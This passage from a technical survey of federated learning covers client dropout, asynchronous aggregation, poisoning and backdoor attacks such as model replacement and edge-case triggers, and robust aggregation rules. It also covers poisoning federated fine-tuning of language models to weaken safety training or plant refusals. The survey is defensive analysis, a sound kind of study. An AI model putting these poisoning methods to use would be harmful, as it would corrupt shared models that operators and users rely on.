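Google lets phones train only when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered connection such as wi-fi, which creates such a link. In a mostly American population, four times as many phones took part at the busiest hour as at the quietest, and in some countries most people rarely have an unmetered connection. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* acknowledges this possible bias but reports that live tests of finished models showed no problem. A test that measures the average over all users could still miss harm to a small group. The share of clients available has since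 remained low. *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* (Garg, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites averages from about 15% to 50% across several production systems and traces.

If the server knows the probability qᵢ that client i takes part, it can correct for uneven participation by dividing that client's weight by qᵢ. In the example, this gives updates from the first group a weight of 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 and those from the second a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2. The average change becomes s(2 − w), and the model settles around 2.

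The correction cannot account for clients that never appear, and for the rest it needs accurate estimates of qᵢ, which are hard to obtain if phones have no lasting identifiers. It also makes training noisier, because a client that appears in 1% of rounds has its weight multiplied by 100 when it does.

The server can also store each client's last update and reuse it whenever that client is absent. Suppose one client from each group takes part, the first in every round and the second only in every third, and each covers 65% of the distance to its optimum. If both report when w = 0, the second client's stored update of +2.6 keeps pushing the model upwards while that client is away. After three rounds the model has overshot 2 and reached 2.77. The second client then reports again, and three rounds later the model is at 1.70. The swings shrink and the model approaches 2, but longer absences or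 larger steps would make them worse. The server also needs to recognise each client and see its individual update, which ten hospitals could accept more easily than millions of phone users.

### When a hospital is missing

When a phone drops out, many others can take its place, but a hospital may be the only client with data on certain kinds of patients. *Revealing the influence of participant failures on model quality* (Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins, 2026) tested this situation with four to eight clients and 30 rounds of FedAvg. One client took part only for two rounds at the start, in the middle, at the end, or at both the start and the end.

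On CIFAR-10, the F1-score averaged over the classes rose whenever the client that was missing for part of training took part. When that client left early, the model gradually lost what it had learned from the client's data. Returning for the last two rounds recovered much of the loss, especially if the client had also taken part at the start, but the model did not match one trained without failures. If the client was the only one with a certain class, when it took part made little difference. On one set of census records, however, the model got worse when the client with the most data returned late.

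If the missing client was absent from testing as well as training, the model's score was too high, because the test data no longer included the cases the model handled worst. A server that stops training once the score is good enough could therefore stop too early.

### Accepting unfinished work

The server can include slow clients by setting a deadline and accepting however many local steps each client has completed. In the example with optima 0 and 4, suppose the first client completes ten steps each round and the second only three, with η = 0.1 and a curvature of 1. They cover 65% and 27% of the distance to their optima, and FedAvg settles at 1.18. If the server rejected the second client's work every time, the model would go to 0.

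Dividing each update by its number of steps, as FedNova does, moves the resting point to 2.32, which is closer to 2 but now above it. FedProx's penalty helps by limiting how far the faster client can move during its extra steps.

The server can also give slow devices less work by sending them only part of the network, but this loses some accuracy. *FLuID* (2023) reports that, in tests with five phones, one of them slow, one such method lost up to 2.5 percentage points of accuracy as the partial network shrank to half the full size.

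Saving unfinished work on the phone is of limited help. Garg and colleagues point out that a disconnected phone cannot send anything until it reconnects. By then the global model has changed, and the saved work is based on an old version.

### Training without rounds

Asynchronous training accepts late updates. Each client downloads the current model, trains and uploads its update when it is ready, without the others having to wait for it. Another client then takes its place immediately. In the simplest version, the server changes the model after every update.

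*Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues, 2021) introduced FedBuff, in which the server collects a fixed number of updates in a buffer, applies their average, then empties the buffer and starts again. With a buffer of one, FedBuff is plain asynchronous training, as *Unbounded Gradients in Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (2022) notes. A buffer also makes it possible to hide individual updates inside a sum, although the cryptographic protocols for that need their own way to recover from dropouts.

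The price of not waiting is staleness, the number of times the server has changed the model since the client downloaded it. A stale update may push the model towards a point it has already passed. FedBuff therefore multiplies an update that is j versions old by

1/√(1 + j)

so an update three versions old counts half as much as a fresh one. A larger buffer also reduces staleness, because the server changes the model less often. If 300 other updates arrive while a phone is training, a buffer of 100 reduces its staleness from 300 versions to about three. But too large a buffer slows learning. In a simulation on tweets with 1,000 clients training at once, FedBuff needed about 190,000 updates to reach its target accuracy with a buffer of 1, 125,000 with a buffer of 10 and 178,000 with a buffer of 100.

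To measure the time saved by not waiting, Nguyen and colleagues also ran FedBuff with a buffer of 1,000, so that every method combined 1,000 updates per step. On two datasets, FedBuff reached the target accuracy 3.6 and 4.1 times as fast as a server that waited for everyone, and 1.25 and 1.41 times as fast as one with over-selection. However, these runs used a much harsher discount, 1/(1 + j)¹⁰, which cuts the weight of an update just one version old to about a thousandth, so they are not evidence that slow clients keep their influence.

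Meta's experiments on real phones are better evidence on that point. Asynchronous training and over-selection took about the same time to process a million updates, but the clients with the most data had a perplexity of 38.5 with asynchronous training and 73.2 with over-selection. The amounts of data on the phones that took part in asynchronous training were statistically indistinguishable from those in training that waited for every phone. With 1,300 phones training at once, asynchronous training reached a target loss 4.3 times as fast as over-selection. Huba and colleagues attribute about half of this speedup to updating the model more often and the rest to avoiding over-selection's bias. With more phones, the speedup grew to about five times.

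The result depends on a population so large that the server can keep choosing new phones at random. If the same ten hospitals train continuously, one that is three times as fast as another sends three times as many updates. In the example with optima 0 and 4, the model would again settle around 1, or lower once the server discounts the slower client's stale updates. Meta's phones also had to meet conditions like Google's and finish within four minutes, so asynchronous training did not help include phones that could not.

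Discounting by age alone can also discard useful information. Garg and colleagues' system, FeLiX, gives an update the weight

c/(1 + j)ᵃ + (1 − c)·min(1.5 − 1/(1 + ℓ)ᵇ, 1)

where ℓ is the client's local loss and a, b and c are settings. A high loss suggests that the model has not yet learned this client's data, so an old update may still be valuable. FeLiX also has phones notify the server when their availability changes, and it tests the current model on some of them to decide which should train next. With up to 300 simulated clients on image and speech data, it reached the target accuracy up to 2.37 times as fast as existing methods.

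### Clients that withhold updates on purpose

FeLiX marks a client as unavailable if it does not respond within 90 seconds of receiving a task. A phone with a flat battery is therefore marked the same way as one whose owner is deliberately withholding an update. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes attacks in which malicious clients withdraw at critical stages of training, or an attacker slows other clients down. In the example with two groups, blocking half of the second group's updates would move the model from 2 to 1.33 without any false updates.

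The survey suggests tracking dropouts over time to find suspicious patterns. That requires the server to recognise clients from one round to the next, and a record of absences still doesn't show their cause, since a shift worker's phone may go offline at the same hours as an attacker's. Correcting for availability can even give more weight to an attacker's update. If a malicious client deliberately takes part in only one round out of 100, the server multiplies the weight of its update by 100.

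## How malicious clients poison a shared model

A client that withholds its updates can only remove its own data from the average, but a client that sends a false update can move the average anywhere. Suppose that ten clients of equal weight train a model with one parameter, and the nine honest ones each send an update of +0.1. If the tenth sends −100.9, the average is (0.9 − 100.9)/10 = −10. In general, a client with weight 1/n can produce any average v by sending

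n·v − (the sum of the other updates)

An attacker usually doesn't know the other clients' updates, but it can outweigh them by sending a large enough update. Adding honest clients doesn't prevent this, because the attacker only has to scale its update in proportion to the number of clients.

FedAvg weights each client's model by the number of examples the client reports, so a malicious client can also gain influence by overstating that number. The server cannot check it without seeing the data. If nine clients hold 600 images each and the tenth claims to hold 534,600, the tenth client's model gets 99% of the weight, even if its update is no larger than anyone else's.

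### What attackers control and what they want

Poisoning is the corruption of the shared model through false data or crafted updates. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the examples on a device, and the client's ordinary software then trains on them. For instance, the attacker might relabel every digit y as 9 − y. In model poisoning, the attacker has broken into the device and writes the update directly.

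Data poisoning is weaker than model poisoning because the update must come from training on some data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No choice of x and y produces a gradient of 50, but an attacker who controls the update can submit 50. A model poisoner also sees the current model whenever the server picks the device, and can adapt from round to round. But data poisoning doesn't require breaking into devices, so an attacker can do it on more of them.

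An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker chooses. The trigger can be an artificial pattern the attacker adds to an image or a natural feature, such as the colour of a car. A natural feature also activates the backdoor when it appears in other people's unaltered photos.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, argued that untargeted attacks are easier to detect because they reduce overall performance. Shejwalkar and colleagues replied that a drop of a few points can go unnoticed for a long time, since the operator doesn't know how accurate the unpoisoned model would have been.

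### Model replacement

The best-known backdoor attack is model replacement, which Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) introduced in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. It works best late in training, when the honest clients' updates largely cancel out. The attacker trains a model w′ that does the ordinary task well but also contains the backdoor, and enlarges the resulting update n-fold. With equal weights, the new global model is

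wₜ₊₁ ≈ wₜ + (1/n)·n(w′ − wₜ) = w′

so the averaging step installs the attacker's model in place of the shared one.

"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on a next-word model trained on posts by 83,293 Reddit users. The image backdoors made the model classify certain cars, such as green ones, as birds. The text backdoors made it complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word. One malicious client in a single round raised accuracy on the backdoor to almost 100% without lowering accuracy on the ordinary task. Poisoning only the client's training data failed in the same test because averaging diluted the effect. The researchers tested each image backdoor on 1,000 images, all made by rotating and cropping only three held-out photos.

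An attacker with several clients gets more chances to take part in training. On the Reddit task, model replacement with 0.01% of the clients, or about eight, was enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. The paper gives two figures for how many clients data poisoning would need to match this, 400 in one place and 2.5% (about 2,000) in another. Either way, model replacement needed at least 50 times fewer clients.

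The backdoors faded as honest clients kept training. A fairly weak one, which completed a common phrase with "Jeep", still worked more than 20 rounds after a single attack. Backdoors inserted in the first rounds of training disappeared quickly, while those inserted close to convergence tended to last much longer. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as less realistic because it assumes a more powerful attacker.

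### Why rare inputs are easier targets

Honest clients remove a backdoor only if their own training pulls the model away from it. Suppose, as a simplification, that honest training undoes a fraction r of the attacker's remaining change in each round. Half of the change is then gone after about seven rounds if r = 0.1, but only after about 69 if r = 0.01. If few honest clients have examples of the trigger, r is small.

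In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor triggered by green cars faded faster than one triggered by a striped wall behind the car, probably because green cars were more like the honest clients' images. In their next-word model, 94% of the parameters represent individual words, and clients update only the words that occur in their own text. The parameters for a rare trigger word therefore stay almost as the attacker left them. Rare triggers also need smaller updates. Replacing one common word in a trigger sentence with a rarer one halved the size of the update needed.

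Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, based their attacks on such rare inputs, which they called edge cases. In one test, the attacker labelled photos of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In another, it labelled sevens from old Swedish church records as ones. The attacks worked when the attacker controlled 0.5% to 1% of the clients, and poisoned data alone were enough to get past some defences. When honest clients held half of the rare examples, correctly labelled, the attack weakened but was still fairly strong.

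They also proved that if small changes to a network's inputs can fool it, then a small change to its parameters can plant a backdoor. The proof requires a layer with at least as many units as there are examples, which few practical networks have. It shows why backdoors are hard to rule out in general, but it doesn't measure how easy they are to plant in a particular model.

### Cover from differing data

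With non-IID data, the server cannot treat every unusual update as an attack. In the earlier two-client example, ten local steps from the global optimum move the first client's model down by 1.95 and the second's up by 0.97. Both clients are honest, but a malicious client could also send −1.95, and the server could not tell the difference from the update alone.

In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to separate malicious from honest updates by comparing them with the main directions of past averages. On CIFAR-10 with strongly skewed labels (α = 0.1), this helped against some attacks, but updates from clients with false labels remained indistinguishable from honest ones.

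Rejecting outliers can also exclude the clients whose data would correct the model. Wang and colleagues gave some honest clients correctly labelled photos of Southwest planes and used Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. Krum never selected an update from the attacker or from those honest clients.

### Clipping and noise

The simplest defence is to limit the size of each update. The server sets a maximum length S and shortens any longer update:

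Δᵢ ← Δᵢ · min(1, S/‖Δᵢ‖)

Clipping shrinks any update larger than a limit S down to that limit. In the example with ten clients, S = 0.2 turns the update of −100.9 into −0.2, and the average becomes +0.07 instead of −10. With equal weights, f malicious clients out of n can shift the average by at most fS/n per round. The server must limit the weights as well, or a client could get around the clipping by claiming to have more data. The server can also add a little random noise to the average to blur small malicious changes, which takes much less noise than a meaningful guarantee of differential privacy would.

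Sun and colleagues tested clipping and added noise on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. One attacker took part in every round and tried to make the model classify certain people's sevens as ones. Most honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task. Clipping at 5 did not stop it, but also adding a little noise reduced its success considerably. Even without a defence, the attack worked less well when the attacker controlled under 1% of the clients.

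Clipping and weak noise protect less well on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the test and reports that, on the digits, clipping with weak noise reduced backdoor accuracy from about 88% to 16%. Clipping left it at 60% to 70% on three Reddit tasks and at 43% on a set of tweets, where adding noise reduced it only to 35%.

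Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that some sentence backdoors survived clipping and light noise when 5% of the clients in a round were malicious. Stricter clipping and heavier noise stopped them but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

An attacker can also stay under the limit and push repeatedly. Suppose that the attacker moves the model by a in each round and honest training undoes a fraction r of the total change. The change then grows until it reaches

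a/r

With 30 clients, S = 3 and one attacker in every round, a is at most 0.1. At that maximum, the total change levels off at 1 if r = 0.1 and at 10 if r = 0.01. Clipping therefore slows the attacker down, but how far the model eventually moves also depends on how strongly honest data pull it back, and that pull is weak for rare inputs.

Wang and colleagues confirmed that small malicious updates can add up. Their attacker took part once every ten rounds, kept each update within the limit and still planted the backdoor. Even an attacker who took part much less often succeeded if training went on long enough. Adding more noise stopped the attack but made the model worse at recognising planes, especially Southwest planes.

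### How many clients can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that laboratory tests greatly exaggerate the danger to large systems. Earlier studies of untargeted attacks assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the clients. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy and modify phones at about $25 each, or take over other people's phones with malware and avoid detection. Someone with that much access could make more money from bank fraud or ransomware.

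They considered it realistic for at most 0.1% of clients to carry out data poisoning and at most 0.01% to carry out model poisoning. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from measurements of real attacks. The table gives their reported percentage accuracy for FedAvg without any defence. FEMNIST is the set of handwritten characters mentioned earlier, and Purchase is a set of shopping records.

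| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain, because elsewhere the paper puts the losses at about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning.

The plain average did this well mainly because the server rarely picked an attacker. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of them malicious, an attacker takes part in only one round in 200. But a single appearance can ruin an undefended model. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured harm by the highest accuracy in any round, so a model that an attacker destroyed in round 400 was still scored on its best accuracy before that. This measure is fair only if the operator notices the damage and goes back to an earlier version.

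An attacker is also more likely to appear in a larger round. The Japanese Gboard model described earlier had 6,500 phones in each round. If 0.01% of the available phones were malicious, about 48% of the rounds would include at least one. The good results for the undefended average therefore do not apply to a system of that size.

The results for clipping are more convincing. With clipping, untargeted attacks reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of the clients were malicious. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, the drop in accuracy stayed below 5 points. Clipping also takes far less computation than more elaborate defences, which matters when thousands of phones send updates in each round.

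These tests covered only untargeted attacks, and the paper acknowledges that false labels can plant a backdoor even in a system with advanced defences. It also assumes that the operator can keep out fake accounts. For federations of banks or hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning harmless. They ruled out model poisoning without testing it, because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software. If those safeguards fail at one of ten hospitals, the attacker controls 10% of the clients in every round.

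### Replies and newer tests

*BadSampler* (2024) accepts the proposed limits and presents an attack designed to work within them. *XFED* (2026) disputes how hard it is to control many clients, arguing that malware could silently infect a significant share of real devices. Its proposed attack does not require those devices to communicate with one another.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, agree that many tests give the attacker unrealistic advantages. If a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round, an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to have at least four malicious clients in 99% of rounds. The researchers therefore tested six backdoor attacks under conditions where the server selected clients at random, clients held differing data, devices were unreliable and the attacker did not enlarge its updates.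 The attacker controlled 1% to 10% of the clients, and the server used FedAvg with no defence against poisoning.

Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets under idealised conditions, but the results depended heavily on the data under the more realistic ones. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. On a set of hospital records, the edge-case attack remained effective while three others mostly failed. One attack on shopping records worked well when a particular share of the clients were malicious, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed, which an operator would probably notice. Controlling more clients did not always make an attack more successful.

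These results show that backdoors can survive realistic conditions, but they don't settle how many clients an attacker can realistically control. A malicious share of 1% to 10% is 100 to 1,000 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for model poisoning. That share may be realistic for a small group of institutions, but for a keyboard with a billion users, the attacker would have to control at least ten million phones.

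Chen and colleagues also list 14 federated learning platforms, 11 of which have no specific defence against poisoning. However, 12 of the 14 support differential privacy, which in federated learning often involves clipping updates. Clipping is also the simplest defence against poisoning, so operators may already have it available.

### Poisoning the fine-tuning of language models

Organisations can also use federated learning to fine-tune a language model on their own instructions and answers. To keep the updates small, they often use LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. A malicious client can try to change how the model responds to users.

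In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024), malicious clients replaced their training data with automatically generated examples of unsafe behaviour. This significantly weakened the model's safety training, and the server could hardly tell the malicious clients from the honest ones. The paper proposes a defence that does not require telling them apart. After federated training, the server generates examples of safe behaviour and fine-tunes the model on them.

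Malicious clients can use safety training to attack a model. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), they taught the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to refuse requests on chosen topics. Refusals became more frequent as the share of malicious clients rose from 1% to 20%. At 20%, the model also tended to become less helpful and less safe overall, because a smaller share of the training data came from honest clients.

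*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) also found federated language models highly vulnerable, but reports that LoRA updates from honest and malicious clients differ enough for the server to filter them. This contradicts the 2024 finding that the server can hardly tell them apart. The filter may simply be better, but a filter that stops known attacks may still miss an attacker who trains to avoid it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already shown that such training could defeat several earlier detectors.

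The evidence on both sides of the dispute comes from simulations. Neither Shejwalkar and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues document an attack on a deployed federated system, and the real incidents that *XFED* cites involve malware on devices, not poisoned federated models. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence of safety, because an operator could easily miss a backdoor that affects rare inputs and leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

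## Aggregation rules that tolerate a minority of bad updates

Clipping limits the norm of each update, but the server still averages the clipped updates. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. The usual assumption is that at most f of the n clients in a round are Byzantine, with f below n/2, because the server could mistake a malicious majority for the honest clients. The server does not need to identify the malicious clients, but most rules require a value for f in advance.

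### What a rule must guarantee

An aggregation rule should at least prevent f Byzantine clients from pushing the result arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is the share of Byzantine clients at which a rule loses this guarantee. It is zero for the average, which one client can move anywhere, and one half for the median of a list of numbers.

A result can stay within bounds and still be useless for training, so newer work also requires it to be close to the average of the honest updates, Δ̄_H. In the terms of *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), a rule R is (f, κ)-robust if, whichever n − f clients make up the honest set H,

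‖R(Δ₁, …, Δₙ) − Δ̄_H‖² ≤ κ · (1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} ‖Δᵢ − Δ̄_H‖²

Here κ is a robustness coefficient that multiplies the variance of the honest updates. It is unrelated to the ratio L/μ in the convergence proofs. If all the honest clients send the same update, the rule must return exactly that update. The definition allows a larger error when the honest updates differ more.

### Five rules

One obvious way to ignore outliers is to choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, showed that two attackers can defeat it. Suppose that five honest clients send values from 0.9 to 1.3 and one attacker sends 100. The second attacker sends 17.6, which is the average of all seven values. No point has a smaller total squared distance than the average, so the server picks 17.6. Their own rule,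 Krum, avoids this by looking only at near neighbours. It and four other common rules work as follows:

- Krum gives each update a score, the sum of ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖² over its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and returns the update with the lowest score.
- The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately and returns the middle one of the n values.
- The trimmed mean also takes each parameter separately. It drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the other n − 2f.
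- The geometric median is the point v that minimises Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ − v‖. The average minimises the sum of squared distances, so distant updates pull harder on it. Here every update pulls equally hard.
- Centred clipping starts from a guess v and repeats the step v ← v + (1/n) Σᵢ (Δᵢ − v) · min(1, S/‖Δᵢ − v‖), where S is the clipping radius. Ordinary clipping is a single step from v = 0.

Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so with ten hospitals it can tolerate up to three attackers. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes one step of Multi-Krum to allow any f below n/2.

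Suppose the updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, with f = 1, and 5.0 is malicious. The honest average is 1.05, but the plain average is 1.84. The median, the geometric median and the trimmed mean, which averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, are all 1.1. Krum scores each update using its two nearest neighbours, so 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest score, 0.02, and it returns one of them. Centred clipping with S = 0.5, starting from 1.0, moves to 1.14 and eventually settles at 1.175, because the malicious update still contributes the maximum difference of 0.5 at every step. Changing the malicious update from 5 to 5,000 would not change the result of any of the five robust rules.

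### Small shifts hidden in honest variation

An attacker can hide a malicious update within the normal variation among honest ones. Honest updates differ a little even on IID data, because each client trains on random batches. In *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), the malicious clients agree on a small shift away from the honest average, within the normal spread of every parameter. They can estimate that spread from their own data, without seeing anyone else's updates.

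In one test on CIFAR-10, 20% of 51 clients were malicious and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Relative to a model trained without an attack, accuracy fell by 28% with the plain average, 45% with the trimmed mean, 66% with Krum and 52% with Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then trims them. The plain average did best because it diluted the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation, whereas Krum selected a single malicious update and applied it in full. The plain average is still unsafe to use, because a single huge update would ruin the model.

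Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) found in *Fall of Empires* that the guarantees limited the aggregate's distance from the honest average but not its direction. Suppose three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, only 0.2 away from the honest average of 0.1, but it has the wrong sign, so it moves the model away from the optimum. The attack gets easier late in training, when the average gradient approaches zero but the noise in the batches remains.

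### Momentum as a defence

A small shift looks innocent in any one round. Over many rounds, honest noise averages out, while the malicious clients keep pushing in the same direction. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that the server has to use this record. For any rule that looks only at the current round, there are problems on which the error never falls below order

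(f/n)σ²/μ

however long training lasts. Here σ² is the variance of the gradient noise and μ is the minimum curvature of the loss.

The server can get the benefit of history without tracking anyone if clients send momentum instead of fresh gradients. Each client keeps a running average of its own gradients,

vᵢ ← βvᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ

and sends vᵢ to the server, which applies a robust rule as before. If the noise is independent from round to round, this multiplies its variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β). With β = 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 23% of its former size. A constant shift does not shrink, so one that used to be a single standard deviation is now 4.4 of them and much easier to exclude.

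The proof assumes that the same clients are malicious in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that the error floor applies to every algorithm if the malicious set can change between rounds. Clients also have to take part often enough to keep their running averages current. Ten hospitals can meet both conditions, but phones that join two or three times a month cannot. Momentum also doesn't correct for lasting differences between clients' data, because these don't average out over time.

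### When honest clients disagree

Suppose ten honest hospitals send updates for one parameter. Seven send 0 and three send 1, perhaps because only those three treat a certain disease. The average is 0.3, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return 0. Under these three rules, the hospitals that sent 1 contribute nothing to the model, although nobody has attacked it. The trimmed mean returns 0.25 with f = 1 and 0 with f = 3. Centred clipping with S = 0.5 settles at 0.21, because it reduces the minority's influence without removing it.

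The same thing happens in real training. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients, on data in which each digit was rarer than the one before. They then used balanced data to test an attack called mimic, in which 5 of 25 clients copied the updates of one honest client. No filter can catch the copies, since they are identical to an honest update. The table gives the percentage accuracy on non-IID data in each test.

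| Rule | No attackers, unequal classes | Mimic attack, balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 92.7 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 91.5 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 37.3 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 78.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 64.3 |

On IID data, accuracy stayed above 97% with every rule in the first test and above 90% in the second. With non-IID data and no attackers, models trained with Krum or either of the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits. Larger batches do not help, because they reduce the noise in each client's gradient but not the differences between clients.

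### Limits that no rule can beat

No aggregation rule can remove this problem completely. Suppose again that the server receives seven 0s and three 1s, but now must allow for up to three malicious clients. If the three 1s are malicious, the honest average is 0. If three of the 0s are malicious, the honest clients sent four 0s and three 1s, and their average is 3/7. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any answer it gives is off by at least 0.21 in one of them.

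This argument also limits κ. In the first case the honest updates are identical, so an (f, κ)-robust rule must return 0. Its squared error in the second case is then three quarters of the honest variance. With general n and f, the same calculation gives

κ ≥ f/(n − 2f)

For three shares of malicious clients, the table compares this limit with the proven coefficients that *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists for the common rules.

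| Rule | f/n = 0.1 | f/n = 0.2 | f/n = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible κ | 0.13 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 2.7 | 36 |
| Centred clipping, ideal radius | 1.0 | 4.0 | 79 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 5.1 | 7.1 | 36 |
| Krum, modified to allow any f below n/2 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 18 |

These are upper limits, so a rule may do better in practice. As f/n approaches zero, the coefficients of the trimmed mean and centred clipping approach zero, but those of the medians approach 4 and that of Krum approaches 6. The medians and Krum can therefore be far from the honest average even when almost no updates are bad, as in the digit experiment.

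The error carries over to the trained model. According to a lower bound that Wang and colleagues quote, no algorithm can guarantee a final squared gradient below ¼(f/n)ζ² if the average squared distance between a client's gradient and the overall honest gradient can be as large as ζ². Their own method has a guarantee of the same order but with a much larger constant. With 10% malicious clients (f/n = 0.1), the guarantee levels off at 36ζ², while the lower bound is 0.025ζ². Karimireddy and colleagues point out that training can still reach the exact optimum if one model can fit every honest client's data perfectly, because all the honest gradients are zero at that model.

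A fixed limit ζ² rules out even simple regression problems, as the convergence proofs for FedAvg showed. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the differences between clients grow with the overall gradient:

(1/|H|) Σ_{i∈H} ‖∇Fᵢ(w) − ∇F_H(w)‖² ≤ ζ² + θ²‖∇F_H(w)‖²

where F_H is the average loss of the honest clients. They proved that the breakdown point is then no longer one half but

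1/(2 + θ²)

A short calculation shows where this comes from. Far from the optimum ζ² hardly matters, and a robust rule's error can be as large as √κ·θ times the length of the overall gradient. If κθ² reaches 1, the error can cancel the gradient and training stops making progress. Putting the lowest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), into the condition κθ² < 1 gives f/n < 1/(2 + θ²). With θ = 1, a third of the clients can stop the training. The lower bound on the final squared gradient, which is of order

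(f/n)ζ² / (1 − (2 + θ²)f/n)

rises from 0.14ζ² with 10% malicious clients to 3ζ² with 30%.

Two recent papers explore ways around these limits. In *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) calculated the differences between clients' gradients for regression instead of assuming a bound on them. When every client draws new examples in each round, θ² shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples, so large enough batches satisfy κθ² < 1 for any fixed κ. This still leaves an error proportional to κ and to the differences between the clients' true parameters.

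For linear regression, the result relies on the inputs having the same spread in every direction at every client, which gives all the clients' losses the same curvature. If half the honest clients have curvature 1 and half have curvature 3, as in the earlier two-client example, θ² must exceed ¼ however many examples they draw, which puts the breakdown point below 44%. Hospitals also reuse the same records from round to round instead of drawing new examples.

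The same group's *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) uses personalisation instead. The clients share most of a network and apply a robust rule only to that part, while each fits its own output layer. If one set of features suits every client, honest clients' updates to the shared part become more alike during training, and the permanent error disappears. The proof assumes that each client fits its output layer exactly in every round and that the shared layers start near the right solution.

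### Bucketing and mixing

For a single shared model, the server can make the updates more alike before it applies an aggregation rule. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, in which the server shuffles the updates, divides them into small buckets and applies the rule to the bucket averages. With seven 0s, three 1s and buckets of two, the median of the five bucket averages is 0.5 in two thirds of shuffles and 0 in the rest. Over many rounds the median averages 0.33, close to the correct 0.3, so the three hospitals influence the model again.

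However, one malicious client can spoil a whole bucket. With ten clients in five buckets, three attackers in different buckets control the median. Without bucketing, the median could withstand four. Averaging updates in buckets of s divides the variance among honest inputs by s, but it can also multiply the malicious share by s. In Wang and colleagues' tests with 20 clients, several rules failed against more than four attackers with bucketing but could handle at least six without it.

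Nearest-neighbour mixing avoids random groups. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself, and then applies the rule. With f = 1 in the hospital example, each 0 becomes 2/9 and each 1 becomes 1/3, so the median is 2/9 instead of 0. If the server allows for three attackers (f = 3), the seven updates nearest to each 0 are all 0s, so the median stays at 0 and the server still ignores the three unusual hospitals.

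Toso and colleagues explain in the regression paper that mixing brings the κ of any robust rule down to order f/n, the best possible order. Like Krum, it requires computing the distance between every pair of updates. One analysis that Wang and colleagues cite proves an improvement only if the malicious share is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth. In their tests on moderately skewed digits, mixing kept accuracy high even with 9 attackers among 20 clients. It failed with 30% attackers and very strong skew, because some of an honest client's nearest neighbours were then malicious.

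### Client sampling and local steps

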